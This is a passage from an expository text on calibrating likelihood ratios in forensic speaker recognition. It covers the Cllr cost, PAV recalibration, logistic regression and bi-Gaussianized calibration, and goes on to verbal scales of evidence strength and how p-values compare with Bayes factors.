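In the simplest case, a = 1, the chance that r exceeds k is e^(-k) under H2 and (1 + k)e^(-k) under H1. Strong evidence for H1 is rare even when H1 is true, because the ratio exceeds 8 in only 0.3 per cent of H1 cases. Strong evidence against H1 is much more common when H2 is true, with the ratio below 1/8 in 12 per cent of cases. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer thought the gamma pair did not resemble real speaker scores at all.

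Cumani used more flexible families, whose densities contain a factor e^(βl), where β controls the skew. Multiplying such a density by e^l changes only β, to β + 1, so the distributions under H1 and H2 belong to the same family. The normal pair has β = -1/2 under H2 and 1/2 under H1, so its two curves are mirror images. The ideal speaker model has β = -1 under H2 and 0 under H1, so only its same-speaker curve is symmetrical.

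### The shape of real speaker scores

Speaker-recognition engineers plot misses against false alarms on scaled axes, where normally distributed scores give a straight line. Its slope is minus the standard deviation of the different-speaker scores divided by that of the same-speaker scores. Calibrated normal LLRs have equal variances, so their line has a slope of -1. Converting scores to LLRs with an increasing function does not change the plot, so raw scores that convert to calibrated normal LLRs this way must also give a slope of -1.

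van Leeuwen and Brümmer wrote that real systems do not show this slope, and that it is not even desirable where false alarms must be very rare. They concluded that well-calibrated real scores will not be normal. Their own data were closer to normal than this suggests. Across their 25 lists of comparisons, the mean slope was -0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.06. They also predicted the Cllr of each list from its equal error rate alone, assuming normality, and the predictions were within about 2 per cent of the best value that recalibration could achieve. However, they measured the slope only for error rates from 0.1 to 50 per cent, so the check does not cover the far tails.

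In larger tests, the problem was in the tails. Brümmer, Swart and van Leeuwen (2014), in *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition*, fitted several calibration functions to about 42 million scores from one system and tested them on about 9 million others. If the scores were normal under both hypotheses, with equal variances, the LLR would be a straight-line function of the score. A straight line was accurate over only part of the range of initial odds, and they had to choose which part.

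Brümmer and colleagues then tried normal curves with separate variances, heavier-tailed Student's t-distributions, and normal-inverse-Gaussian distributions, which can be both heavy-tailed and lopsided. The normal-inverse-Gaussian distributions did best. Surprisingly, the t-distributions did worse than the normal curves, despite being more flexible. Brümmer and colleagues suspected this was because a symmetrical curve has to thicken both tails to fit lopsided scores. They were reluctant to recommend the normal-inverse-Gaussian distributions before testing them on other data.

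Cumani did further tests with scores from the 2010, 2012 and 2019 evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the 2019 data, the different-speaker scores had the long left tail that the theory predicts. Cumani calibrated one system with equal-variance normal curves and with three more flexible shapes. On Cllr, which covers a wide range of thresholds, the normal curves scored 0.263 and the others between 0.220 and 0.266. On the evaluation's main measure, which concentrates on strict thresholds where false alarms are penalized heavily, the normal curves scored 0.843 and the others 0.406 to 0.409. The lowest possible value was 0.405. After the standard step of rescaling each recording's list of numbers to a common length, the normal curves scored 0.559 and the others 0.417 to 0.423.

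## Measuring miscalibration and correcting it

Few systems produce calibrated log-likelihood ratios without correction. Laboratories therefore run a system on cases where they know which hypothesis is true, measure how far its output is from calibrated values, and fit a function that converts the raw scores into better-calibrated log-likelihood ratios.

### Cases with known answers

A laboratory usually builds its test cases by pairing samples. With two recordings of each of 50 speakers, it can make 50 same-speaker comparisons and 1,225 different-speaker comparisons (50 × 49/2). Most measures average each kind separately, so that the 1,225 don't outweigh the 50.

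The laboratory needs one set of cases to calibrate the system and another to test it, because a function fitted to one set also fits the chance features of that set. If data are scarce, it can use cross-validation. It leaves out the speakers in one comparison, fits the function to data from all the other speakers, applies it to the comparison left out, and repeats this for every comparison.

### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

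Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez introduced the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) for speaker recognition in 2006:

Cllr = 1/2 × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over H1 cases + average of log₂(1 + LR) over H2 cases]

If someone starts from even odds and believes a reported ratio LR, they give H1 a probability of LR/(1 + LR). The penalty for each case is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that this person gives to the truth. A reported LLR of 0 leaves the probability at one half, so the penalty is 1 whichever hypothesis is true, and a system that always reports an LLR of 0 has a Cllr of 1. A perfect system has a Cllr of 0.

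| Reported LR | LLR in nats | Penalty if H1 is true | Penalty if H2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.14 | 3.46 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.014 | 6.66 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.0014 | 9.97 |

Suppose a system points to the right hypothesis nine times out of ten, whichever is true, and always reports the same strength. The correct likelihood ratio for its reports is 9. If it reports 9, its Cllr is 0.47. If it reports 100, the Cllr is 0.68, and if it reports 1,000, the Cllr is 1.00, no better than reporting nothing. Reporting the correct value always gives the lowest average penalty, and statisticians call a penalty with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. The system that doubled every LLR has a Cllr of 0.62, compared with 0.51 for the true values.

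It is hard to say what counts as a good Cllr. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated or partly automated systems and found that 80 reported Cllr. Almost all the speaker recognition papers reported it, but none of the DNA papers did. Values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 for speaker recognition and from 0.12 to 1.66 for face comparison, where the highest value is worse than a system would get by always reporting a log-likelihood ratio of 0. The spread may come more from the test data than from the methods, so the review recommended that laboratories test their systems on shared public datasets.

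### Splitting the cost in two

A high Cllr can come from poor discrimination or poor calibration. Analysts separate the two by using the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV) to find the best recalibration of the test results that doesn't change their order, and then calculating Cllr again.

Suppose we sort eight test cases, four H1 and four H2, from lowest to highest reported ratio, and give each H1 case the value 1 and each H2 case the value 0. The values in order are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. If a higher reported ratio means stronger evidence for H1, the share of H1 cases should never fall as we move up the list. Wherever it does, PAV merges the neighbouring cases and gives them their average value.

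The second and third cases (1, 0) are out of order, so they are averaged to 1/2 each. The fourth case, 0, is lower than 1/2, so the second, third and fourth cases are averaged to 1/3 each. The fifth and sixth (1, 0) become 1/2 each. The sequence is now 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1, which never decreases, so the algorithm stops.

Each group's new likelihood ratio is the group's share of all H1 cases divided by its share of all H2 cases. The group of three contains one of the four H1 cases and two of the four H2 cases, so its ratio is (1/4)/(2/4) = 1/2.

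| Case | Truth | Reported LR | Penalty | LR after PAV | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H2 | 1/50 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | H1 | 1/10 | 3.46 | 1/2 | 1.58 |
| 3 | H2 | 1/5 | 0.26 | 1/2 | 0.58 |
| 4 | H2 | 1/2 | 0.58 | 1/2 | 0.58 |
| 5 | H1 | 2 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | H2 | 5 | 2.58 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | H1 | 20 | 0.07 | infinite | 0 |
| 8 | H1 | 50 | 0.03 | infinite | 0 |

The Cllr of the reported ratios is 0.95. After PAV it is 0.59, which analysts call Cllr-min and treat as the loss from imperfect discrimination. The difference, 0.36, is Cllr-cal, the loss from imperfect calibration. Brümmer and colleagues note that the same PAV solution is best under every proper scoring rule.

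The infinite ratios in the last two rows show the weakness of the method. Two H1 cases at the top of the list cannot justify certainty, but PAV minimises the penalty on these eight cases alone. Even a system that reported random numbers would get a Cllr-min below 1 whenever its highest number fell on an H1 case.

### Plots and other tests

A single number does not show where a system goes wrong. A Tippett plot shows how often the evidence was misleading and how strongly. Its horizontal axis is the reported ratio, and the usual version has one curve for the share of H1 cases that received at least that ratio and another for the share of H2 cases. Combined with the 1/k bound, the plot can also reveal bad calibration. For example, a system that reports a ratio of 100 or more in 5 per cent of H2 cases cannot be calibrated, because the bound allows at most 1 per cent.

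An empirical cross-entropy plot extends Cllr to other initial odds. With initial odds o, the penalties become log₂(1 + 1/(o × LR)) and log₂(1 + o × LR), and the two averages are weighted by the initial probabilities of H1 and H2. At even odds this is Cllr. For the eight cases, the weighted penalty at odds of 1 to 10 is 0.39, so the reports would help a user who would otherwise have a penalty of 0.44. At odds of 10 to 1 it is 0.48, so the reports would harm the user, because the penalty for ignoring them is still 0.44.

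Brümmer and colleagues plotted error rates instead of penalties. At each value of the initial odds, they divided the error rate of someone who follows the reports by the error rate of someone who always chooses the initially more probable hypothesis. When the odds against H1 are 55 to 1, this ratio is about 0.9 for the calibrated system in the doubling example and about 1.7 for the doubled one. They drew the curve only where the test data contained at least 30 misses and 30 false alarms, because a rate based on fewer errors is unreliable.

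The measure devPAV summarises a plot of the recalibrated LLRs against the reported ones. If the system were calibrated, the points would lie on the diagonal. The measure is the area between the PAV line and the diagonal, from the lowest reported LLR in any H1 case to the highest in any H2 case, divided by the length of that range. For the eight cases it is 0.31 in base-10 logarithms, so the reported ratios are typically wrong by a factor of about 2.

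Two older tests rely on the fact that true likelihood ratios should average 1 over the H2 cases, and their reciprocals should average 1 over the H1 cases. In the example the averages are 1.43 and 2.64, but a single case contributes most of each. Large samples don't remove this problem when a system discriminates well. For calibrated normal LLRs with a mean of 6 nats, half of the average over H2 cases comes from LLRs above 6, which occur in only about one H2 case in 3,800. A laboratory with 300 H2 cases would usually see none, and its average would fall well below 1 even though its LLRs were calibrated.

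The other test is the 1/k bound with k = 2, which allows a likelihood ratio of 2 or more in at most half of H2 cases. This bound is too easy to satisfy, since even the system that doubled every LLR gives a ratio that high in only 12 per cent of H2 cases.

### Which measure to trust

*Measuring calibration of likelihood-ratio systems* (Vergeer, van Schaik and Sjerps, 2021) compared these measures on simulated, normally distributed LLRs, with equal error rates from 24 down to 0.18 per cent and between 50 and 300 H1 cases. The researchers miscalibrated some sets by making the LLRs too high, too low, too extreme or too weak, and others by adding one grossly misleading value. A good measure had to separate the miscalibrated sets from the calibrated ones and give similar values for all the calibrated ones. The two averages and the rate of misleading evidence often failed. Cllr-cal did better, and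 devPAV, the paper's own measure, did as well as Cllr-cal or clearly better in almost every condition.

In the same year Morrison objected to both PAV measures. He drew 50 H1 scores and 1,225 H2 scores from known normal distributions, calibrated a system on them, tested it on a second sample of the same size, and repeated this 10,000 times. The Cllr values centred on 0.240, the value the true likelihood ratios would give. After PAV they were substantially lower, because PAV had overfitted the random variation in the test sample. The difference, Cllr-cal, therefore suggested miscalibration where there was none. He then simulated perfectly calibrated systems that differed in discrimination and sample size. Across these systems, the median Cllr-cal varied 27-fold and the median devPAV varied fivefold.

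Morrison concluded that a forensic laboratory does not need a numerical measure of miscalibration for a system it has already calibrated. He argued that the laboratory should instead show that it used a suitable function and suitable data, and that a Cllr above 1 or a Tippett plot would reveal gross errors. He limited this argument to casework and did not extend it to research or to choosing between systems.

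*Consistency Metrics for LR-Systems* (Klomp, 2024), a master's thesis written with the Netherlands Forensic Institute, dropped the assumption that the LLRs are normally distributed. To make realistic calibrated sets, Klomp took the distribution of LLRs in different-source cases and multiplied the frequency of each value by its likelihood ratio, which by idempotence gives the distribution for same-source cases. Cllr-cal was best at distinguishing calibrated systems from miscalibrated ones, but its value varied among calibrated systems. DevPAV varied less across datasets and sample sizes. A third measure, based on the method Hannig and Iyer used for car paint, performed much like devPAV but did not work on small datasets.

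These results can be reconciled because Cllr-cal and devPAV respond to miscalibration but also depend on sample size and discrimination. No fixed pass mark therefore suits every laboratory. A laboratory could simulate many calibrated systems with the same discrimination and number of cases as its own, and check whether its own value is unusual among theirs. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's software guide, *Assessing LR system performance*, lists Cllr, Cllr-min, Cllr-cal and devPAV. Like Klomp, it uses "consistency" for what most of the literature calls calibration.

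### Fitting a straight line

The usual repair has two stages. A complicated model compares the two recordings or samples and produces a score s, and a simple function then converts the score into an LLR. Even a modest number of cases is enough to fit a function with only two unknown numbers, and the commonest choice is a straight line:

LLR = a × s + b

The slope a corrects scores that are too extreme or too weak, and the offset b corrects scores that are biased toward one hypothesis. If the system doubles every LLR, the right values are a = 1/2 and b = 0.

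Logistic regression chooses a and b to minimize the total penalty on the calibration cases. When the two kinds of case have equal weight, this total is Cllr. There is no formula for the best a and b, so a computer adjusts them in small steps until the penalty stops falling.

If every H1 score is higher than every H2 score, the fitting steps never end, because a steeper line always lowers the penalty and the fitted ratios become more extreme without limit. Small samples of scores from a good system often separate this way, so analysts may use regularisation, which adds a second penalty for steep lines. In *System performance as a function of calibration methods*, Wang and Hughes tested regularised logistic regression and a Bayesian model, among other methods, for forensic voice comparison, where sample size can substantially affect a system's output.

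Other ways of placing the line can cause miscalibration. Morrison describes a procedure that shifts the scores until 10 per cent of different-speaker comparisons come out above 0. This may suit an investigator who can tolerate 10 per cent false alarms, but the shifted scores are deliberately miscalibrated as measures of the strength of evidence, unless 10 per cent happens to be the right figure.

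One line may not suit all the initial odds it has to cover. Brümmer and colleagues fitted lines with the H1 cases weighted at 0.0007 (their real share of the training scores), 0.5 or 0.92. Each line worked well for users whose initial probability of H1 was near its weight, and most worked less well at other initial probabilities.

### The closed-form normal method

If the scores are normal with the same variance under both hypotheses, a formula gives the line directly. Let m1 and m2 be the average scores of the H1 and H2 cases, and v their common variance. The logarithm of the ratio of the two normal curves at s is

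[(s - m2)² - (s - m1)²]/(2v) = [(m1 - m2)/v] × [s - (m1 + m2)/2]

so

a = (m1 - m2)/v and b = -a × (m1 + m2)/2

Van Leeuwen and Brümmer published this method in 2013. They reached the same formulas by requiring the calibrated values to have opposite means and a variance of twice the mean's absolute value. In real data the two variances differ, so v is a weighted average of them, and the user chooses the weights.

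If the scores average 6 in H1 cases and 3 in H2 cases, with a variance of 1, then a = 3 and b = -13.5. The calibrated values have means of 4.5 and -4.5 and a variance of 9, as the normal result requires.

In the eight test cases, the reported LLRs average 1.32 in H1 cases and -1.15 in H2 cases, and the average variance is 4.84. The formulas for the line give a = 0.51 and b = -0.04, which roughly halves every reported LLR. The reported ratio of 50 becomes 7.1, and the misleading 1/10 becomes 0.29. Cllr falls from 0.95 to 0.81, compared with 0.59 after PAV. The line has only two adjustable numbers and cannot fit every chance feature of these cases, so its Cllr is a more believable forecast for new cases than PAV's, though eight cases are far too few to rely on either.

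In the much larger 2013 experiment, Van Leeuwen and Brümmer fitted the line to 427,375 comparisons from a 2008 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They tested it on 10,007,900 comparisons from the 2010 evaluation, in the 25 combinations of speech length described earlier. The average Cllr was 0.375, against 0.376 for logistic regression. The average Cllr-min was 0.370, so better calibration could have lowered the Cllr of either method only slightly.

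They still did not recommend the formula as a general technique, because it was likely to fail when scores did not look normal. Cumani's results on the 2019 scores described earlier supported their caution. Logistic regression had a Cllr of 0.245, against 0.263 for the normal method, and at strict thresholds the gap was much wider, 0.409 against 0.843. When Morrison made the H1 scores lopsided in simulations, both methods became less accurate, but logistic regression lost less accuracy.

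### Steps, curves and heavier tails

PAV can also serve as the calibration function, fitted to one set of cases and applied to others, where it maps scores to LLRs as a step function. On the 9 million test scores of Brümmer and colleagues, it was very accurate except where the initial odds of H1 were very low. They attributed this to overtraining, because only the few highest different-speaker scores determine the function there. The function is also flat or infinite beyond the last overlapping scores, where strong evidence usually lies.

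Another approach is to fit a curve to each set of scores and take the logarithm of the ratio of the two curves. With kernel density estimates, which are smoothed histograms, a higher score can give a lower LLR, even though it indicates a better match. The normal-inverse-Gaussian curves that did best in the 2014 comparison need four parameters for each hypothesis. Brümmer and colleagues had trouble fitting them because their first algorithms kept getting stuck.

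Cumani kept the straight line but replaced the pair of normal distributions it was based on with the more flexible calibrated families described earlier. With variance-gamma curves, one of those families, the line did about as well as logistic regression at strict thresholds.

The main advantage of modeling both score distributions is that it can work without labels showing which scores come from the same speaker and which from different speakers. A company that records phone calls may have millions of scores from its own customers but no record of who was speaking. Logistic regression can't be used there because it needs labels. A model of both distributions can still be fitted to all the scores as a mixture. Idempotence links the two distributions, so the many different-speaker scores help locate the few same-speaker ones.

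Cumani tested this on the 2019 scores with the labels removed. When same-speaker comparisons made up 0.5 per cent of the total, the variance-gamma model had a Cllr of 0.289, compared with 0.253 when it had the labels. The normal model did worse than a system that ignores the recordings. The upper tail of the different-speaker scores fell off faster than a normal curve, so the model treated the few same-speaker scores as part of that tail and placed its same-speaker curve outside the range of the real same-speaker scores.

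### Bi-Gaussianized calibration

A straight line can shift and stretch a distribution, but it can't change its shape. In 2024 Morrison proposed bending the scores so that their distribution comes close to a calibrated normal pair. The main version works as follows:

1. Calculate scores for a set of training cases whose answers are known.
2. Calibrate them provisionally, for example by logistic regression, and calculate Cllr.
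3. Find the calibrated normal pair that has the same Cllr. Morrison fitted an approximate formula for its variance, σ² = -(1/c) × ln[ln(Cllr)/k + 1], with k = 17.7 and c = 0.00933. A Cllr of 0.24 gives a σ of about 3, and therefore means of about 4.5 and -4.5.
4. Pool the original scores, giving the H1 cases and the H2 cases half the weight each, and find what share of the total weight lies at or below each score.
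5. Replace each score with the LLR that has the same share of the normal pair below it.

With a σ of 3, the score with half the pooled weight below it becomes an LLR of 0. A score with a quarter of the weight below it becomes -4.5, and one with nine tenths below it becomes about 7. The same conversion then applies to the score in the actual case. Another version skips the provisional calibration and chooses the pair of normal distributions by its equal error rate.

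Morrison compared the method with logistic regression and PAV on two sets of simulated scores, on voice recordings from 61 speakers, and on fragments from 320 glass sources.

| Test data | Bi-Gaussianized | Logistic regression | PAV | True ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, normal | 0.216 | 0.213 | 0.220 | 0.212 |
| Simulated, lopsided | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Voices | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.168 | unknown |
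| Glass | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 | unknown |

The numbers are Cllr values, and they hardly differ. On the lopsided data, logistic regression scored better than the true ratios. This can only be luck, so a difference of 0.004 means little with 100 H1 cases.

The methods differ more in their extreme values. About 80 per cent of the different-source glass comparisons had scores too low for the software to calculate, and Morrison set them to the lowest finite score. Logistic regression turned that score into an LLR of -175, a likelihood ratio of about 10⁷⁶ in favour of different sources. Bi-Gaussianized calibration turned it into -12.9, a ratio of roughly 400,000. But its largest ratio in favour of a common source was 10¹⁵, more than data from 320 sources can support. An earlier method for limiting such values would have capped them at about 34,000 on the same data.

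To study small samples, Morrison drew 1,000 training sets from a known pair of normal distributions, first with 100 sources and then with 50, and tested each result on 20,000 new cases. PAV performed worst. Logistic regression usually did slightly better than the new method, but it occasionally did very badly, while the new method's failures were milder.

Morrison argues that, of two systems with the same Cllr, the one whose LLRs are closer to a calibrated normal pair is better. The argument fails if the correct LLRs are not normal. The earlier system that is calibrated on a mixture of clear recordings (m = 8) and noisy ones (m = 0.5) has a Cllr of 0.47, so the target is a normal pair with means of about 2.3 and -2.3. A correct LLR of 8 would become 3.8, and the report would give a likelihood ratio of 45 instead of 3,000. Step 5 can't detect the mistake because it ignores which cases are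 H1 and which are H2.

The target does make the reports easier to illustrate. A laboratory can show the two normal curves with a vertical line at the reported value, and the ratio of the curves' heights at that line is the reported likelihood ratio. Morrison left it to later research to test whether jurors understand the graph.

### Recent work

Noé and colleagues (2025) used the normal result for several hypotheses to train a classifier whose outputs already form a calibrated likelihood function. The target distribution therefore shapes the model from the start instead of correcting it afterwards. Their work is mainly theoretical, with a single application. Barlow and colleagues (2026) left the LambdaG authorship model unchanged and corrected its scores for length and repetition, which a single straight-line fit for all texts would ignore.

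## Strength of evidence: units, verbal scales and p-values

Someone who receives a calibrated report of 12 decibans should multiply the odds by about 16. Most people would also want to know whether that is strong evidence. Good believed that people could develop a feel for decibans. Other statisticians have attached words such as "strong" to ranges of the scale. Many scientists judge strength by p-values, which are based on different reasoning.

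### Can people perceive a deciban?

Good extended Turing's analogy between the deciban and the decibel. A decibel is about the smallest difference in loudness that people can hear. In 1979 Good claimed that people can intuitively notice a change of one deciban in the weight of evidence, or perhaps half of one, but hardly anything smaller. A deciban raises a probability of 50 per cent to about 56 per cent, and a probability of 99 per cent to only 99.2 per cent. Half a deciban raises 50 per cent to 52.9 per cent.

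Good gave no measurements to support the claim. Psychologists have since done related work, measuring how far people's stated probabilities move when they see evidence of known weight.

In *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968), the psychologist Ward Edwards described a typical problem. One bag holds 700 red and 300 blue poker chips, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag by tossing a coin, draws 12 chips from it with replacement, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the evidence is worth (7/3)⁴, or 14.7 decibans, and the probability that the chips came from that bag is 97 per cent. Most people answer between 70 and 80 per cent, as if the evidence were worth only 4 to 6 decibans, a tendency psychologists call conservatism.

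People do not always underreact, however. Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, told 35 students that a spun coin landed on one side three times in five, but not which side. The students saw the results of different numbers of spins and stated their confidence that the coin favoured heads. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 3/2 and each tail multiplies them by 2/3, so the weight of evidence depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. The four results below all have five more heads than tails, which is worth 8.8 decibans.

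| Heads | Tails | Correct probability | Median answer | Weight implied by the answer (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 92.5% | 10.9 |
| 7 | 2 | 88% | 77% | 5.2 |
| 11 | 6 | 88% | 64.5% | 2.6 |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% | 1.8 |

The students responded mainly to how lopsided the result was and too little to the number of spins. In a regression where Bayes' rule would give the two equal weight, the median coefficients were 0.81 for lopsidedness and 0.31 for the number of spins. This pattern can produce overconfidence when samples are small and extreme, and conservatism when they are large and moderate.

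Neither experiment measured the smallest change people could notice, so Good may have been right about that. But being able to notice small changes doesn't mean people can judge totals accurately, and here the same evidence produced answers 9 decibans apart.

Good suggested checking intuition by splitting the evidence into pieces, judging the factor for each, and seeing whether the results agree with a direct judgement of the final odds. He also thought a ratio was easier to judge than its two probabilities, which in legal cases are often smaller than 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

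### What "strong" means

Each label in the table applies from the factor in its row up to the next label in the same column.

| Factor | Decibans | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery | Royall | European forensic guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | barely worth mentioning | not worth more than a bare mention | weak | |
| 2 | 3.0 | | | | weak |
| 3 | 4.8 | | positive | | |
| 3.16 | 5 | substantial | | | |
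| 8 | 9.0 | | | fairly strong | |
| 10 | 10 | strong | | | moderate |
| 20 | 13.0 | | strong | | |
| 31.6 | 15 | very strong | | | |
| 32 | 15.1 | | | strong | |
| 100 | 20 | decisive | | | moderately strong |
| 150 | 21.8 | | very strong | | |
| 1,000 | 30 | | | | strong |
| 10,000 | 40 | | | | very strong |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | | | | extremely strong |

"Strong" evidence begins at 10 decibans on Jeffreys's scale and at 30 in the 2015 guideline of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, which requires a factor 100 times as large. Six sixes in twelve throws give a factor of 16.8, which is strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale, positive on Kass and Raftery's, fairly strong on Royall's and moderate under the forensic guideline.

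The cut-offs were chosen mostly for convenient arithmetic. Jeffreys used steps of half a power of ten, or 5 decibans. He remarked that users of significance tests spoke of the 5 per cent level much as he would of a factor of √10, and of the 1 per cent level much as he would of a factor of 10. Kass and Raftery took twice the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, which has the same scale as the likelihood ratio test statistic, and divided it at 2, 6 and 10. These correspond to factors of 2.7, 20 and 148, which they rounded. They also offered a version of Jeffreys's scale that merges "strong" with "very strong". The forensic guideline uses powers of ten and extends much further, since a DNA match can give a factor above a million.

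Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, notes that Royall treated a ratio of 8 as fairly strong evidence, and asks why. Royall's answer was a thought experiment. One urn contains only white balls, and another contains half white balls. Someone draws from one of the urns, replacing the ball each time. Each white ball drawn doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of the all-white urn, so three in a row give a ratio of 8 and five in a row give 32. This ties the label to something people can picture, but a reader who finds three white balls unimpressive has no reason to accept it.

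None of the scales accounts for the initial odds. A factor of 100, which Jeffreys called decisive, brings the die from the hat of 101 only to even odds. Words like "decisive" describe a conclusion, which a likelihood ratio alone cannot justify.

### Six sixes and a p-value

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a chosen hypothesis, called the null hypothesis, is true. Scientists often treat a p-value below 0.05 as "significant" evidence against the null hypothesis.

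Under the null hypothesis that the die is fair, the probability of six or more sixes in twelve throws is 0.0079, or 1 in 126. The factor against the fair die is only 16.8. Good called it a familiar fallacy, perpetrated by reputable scientists, to conclude from the probability that the odds against the fair die are 126 to 1.

The reciprocal of the p-value, 126, is larger than the likelihood ratio, 16.8, for two reasons. First, using the reciprocal amounts to assuming that the rival hypothesis made six or more sixes certain. The loaded die produces them only 17.8 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio for "six or more" is 0.178/0.0079, or 22. Second, the thrower got exactly six, which is the weakest evidence among the results that the p-value includes. Seven sixes would have had a likelihood ratio of 42, and eight would have had 105.

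No other loaded die could give a factor of 126 either. The one that fits the result best shows a six half the time, and its factor is 34. Good stated as a general rule that a Bayes factor is smaller than the reciprocal of the tail probability. In his own die example, the tail probability was 1/1,670 and the Bayes factor was about 100, which is 16.7 times smaller than the reciprocal.

By Turing's theorem on averages, a likelihood ratio against the null hypothesis averages 1 when the null is true. The reciprocal of a p-value can have an infinite average, because a p-value that can take any value between 0 and 1 is evenly spread over that range when the null is true. Chugg and colleagues describe formulas that turn a p-value into a valid e-value, such as 1/(2√p), which gives 5.6 for the six sixes. They warn that such conversions usually produce weaker evidence than an e-value designed for the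 problem.

P-values also vary greatly when someone repeats an experiment. Morgenthaler and Staudte, in *Evidence for Alternative Hypotheses*, prefer a scale on which the evidence is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1, so that a researcher can report "3 ± 1". In the simplest case, the measure is the distance between the sample average and the null value, divided by the standard error. If its expected value is 2, repetitions will often give values between 1 and 3, which correspond to one-sided p-values of 0.16 and 0.0013.

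They also object to taking likelihood ratios at face value. In the same experiment, the likelihood ratio for the true value against the null ranges from 1 to 55 as their measure increases from 1 to 3. But a calibrated ratio already allows for this spread, as it did in Good's example with a mean of 16 decibans.

### Good's urn

A result can be significant at the 5 per cent level and still favour the null hypothesis. Good imagined a casino game with an urn containing 100 balls, some black and some white. The player draws a ball, wins a dollar if it is black, and puts it back. The null hypothesis is that there are 50 balls of each colour.

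If the null hypothesis is true, the number of black balls after N draws has a mean of N/2 and a standard deviation of √N/2. Suppose the result is two standard deviations above the mean, which is N/2 + √N. The two-sided p-value is then 0.0455, however large N is.

The nearest rival is 51 black balls. Each black draw has a factor of 51/50 in favour of the rival, and each white draw has a factor of 49/50. After 90,000 draws with 45,300 black, the LLR for the rival is

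45,300 × ln(1.02) + 44,700 × ln(0.98) = 897.06 - 903.06 = -6.00

The standard deviation is 150, so the result is two standard deviations above the 45,000 expected from 50 black balls and four below the 45,900 expected from 51. The heights of a normal curve at those distances are e⁻² and e⁻⁸ of its peak, so the result favours the null hypothesis by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, which is 6 nats or 26 decibans.

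Good's approximate formula for the LLR in favour of the rival is 2q√N - q²N/2, where q = 0.02 is twice the difference between 0.51 and 0.50. The first term grows with √N and the second with N, so when N is large enough the LLR becomes negative, which favours the null hypothesis.

| Draws | Black | Share black | LLR for 50 black against 51 (nats) | Factor for 50 black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 51.0% | -2 | 1/7.4 |
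| 40,000 | 20,200 | 50.5% | 0 | 1 |
| 90,000 | 45,300 | 50.3% | 6 | 400 |
| 160,000 | 80,400 | 50.25% | 16 | 9 million |
| 1,000,000 | 501,000 | 50.1% | 160 | 3 × 10⁶⁹ |

Every row has a p-value of 0.0455. After 90,000 draws, 51 black balls fits the data far better than any other alternative to 50, so averaging over all the alternatives still gives no evidence against the null hypothesis of 50. If every number of black balls from 0 to 100 was equally probable at the start, the probability of 50 is now 99.75 per cent.

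The example depends on there being no possible number of black balls between 50 and 51. A spun coin could have any chance of heads, and Good admitted that this makes the argument less clear-cut. If every chance of heads is equally probable under the rival hypothesis, 45,300 heads in 90,000 spins favour a fair coin by about 32 to 1. A result of 60 heads in 100 spins is also two standard deviations too high, but it leaves the odds almost unchanged. If the rival hypothesis had instead fixed the chance at 50.33 per cent in advance, the 45,300 heads would favour it over a fair coin by e², or about 7.4 to 1. No result two standard deviations from the null can favour a rival by more than this, whatever the sample size.

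Good suggested a rough correction for a small p-value from N observations. He multiplied it by √(N/100) and treated the result, if still small, as if it came from 100 observations. A p-value of 0.0455 from 900 draws becomes 0.14. He credited Joseph Berkson with arguing in 1942 that a small p-value is evidence against a hypothesis only if some alternative would make the small value more probable.

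Herman Rubin agreed that significance was the wrong criterion for the urn, but he warned against believing the model, because no real urn gives every ball exactly the same chance of being drawn. With enough draws, a tiny departure from one half would show up, and it would have to be due to something other than the number of black balls.

### Does a ratio of 10 mean the same thing everywhere?

The urn example shows that the same p-value can correspond to very different evidence at different sample sizes. Chugg and colleagues include "same score, same evidence" among the properties people want from a measure of evidence. They find that likelihood ratios have this property and p-values do not, though some philosophers doubt that likelihood ratios have it.

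In 1972, Hacking reviewed *Likelihood*, in which the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards measured support by the log-likelihood ratio, without using initial probabilities. When asked what his numbers meant, Edwards would answer that people learn by using them. Hacking compared this to someone used to Fahrenheit learning what 30°C feels like by spending a summer in the south of France. He accepted this answer, but was worried by Edwards's faith that a given log-likelihood ratio means the same in every problem.

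Hacking argued that physical probabilities do not have this difficulty, because two events with the same probability tend to happen equally often, however different they are. He knew of no comparable argument for likelihood ratios outside Bayesian statistics.

Hacking's example was a captured enemy tank with the serial number 2176, where serial numbers start at 1. If the enemy made N tanks and every tank was equally likely to be captured, the probability of this number is 1/N. The likelihood ratio for 2,176 tanks against 3,000 is therefore 3,000/2,176, or 1.38. If we measure the width of a grating with normally distributed errors, the likelihood ratio is also 1.38 for a true width equal to the measurement against one 0.8 standard deviations away. Hacking was not inclined to say that the relative support was exactly the same in the two cases. He later gave up the law of likelihood, as the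 philosopher Deborah Mayo recounts in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018).

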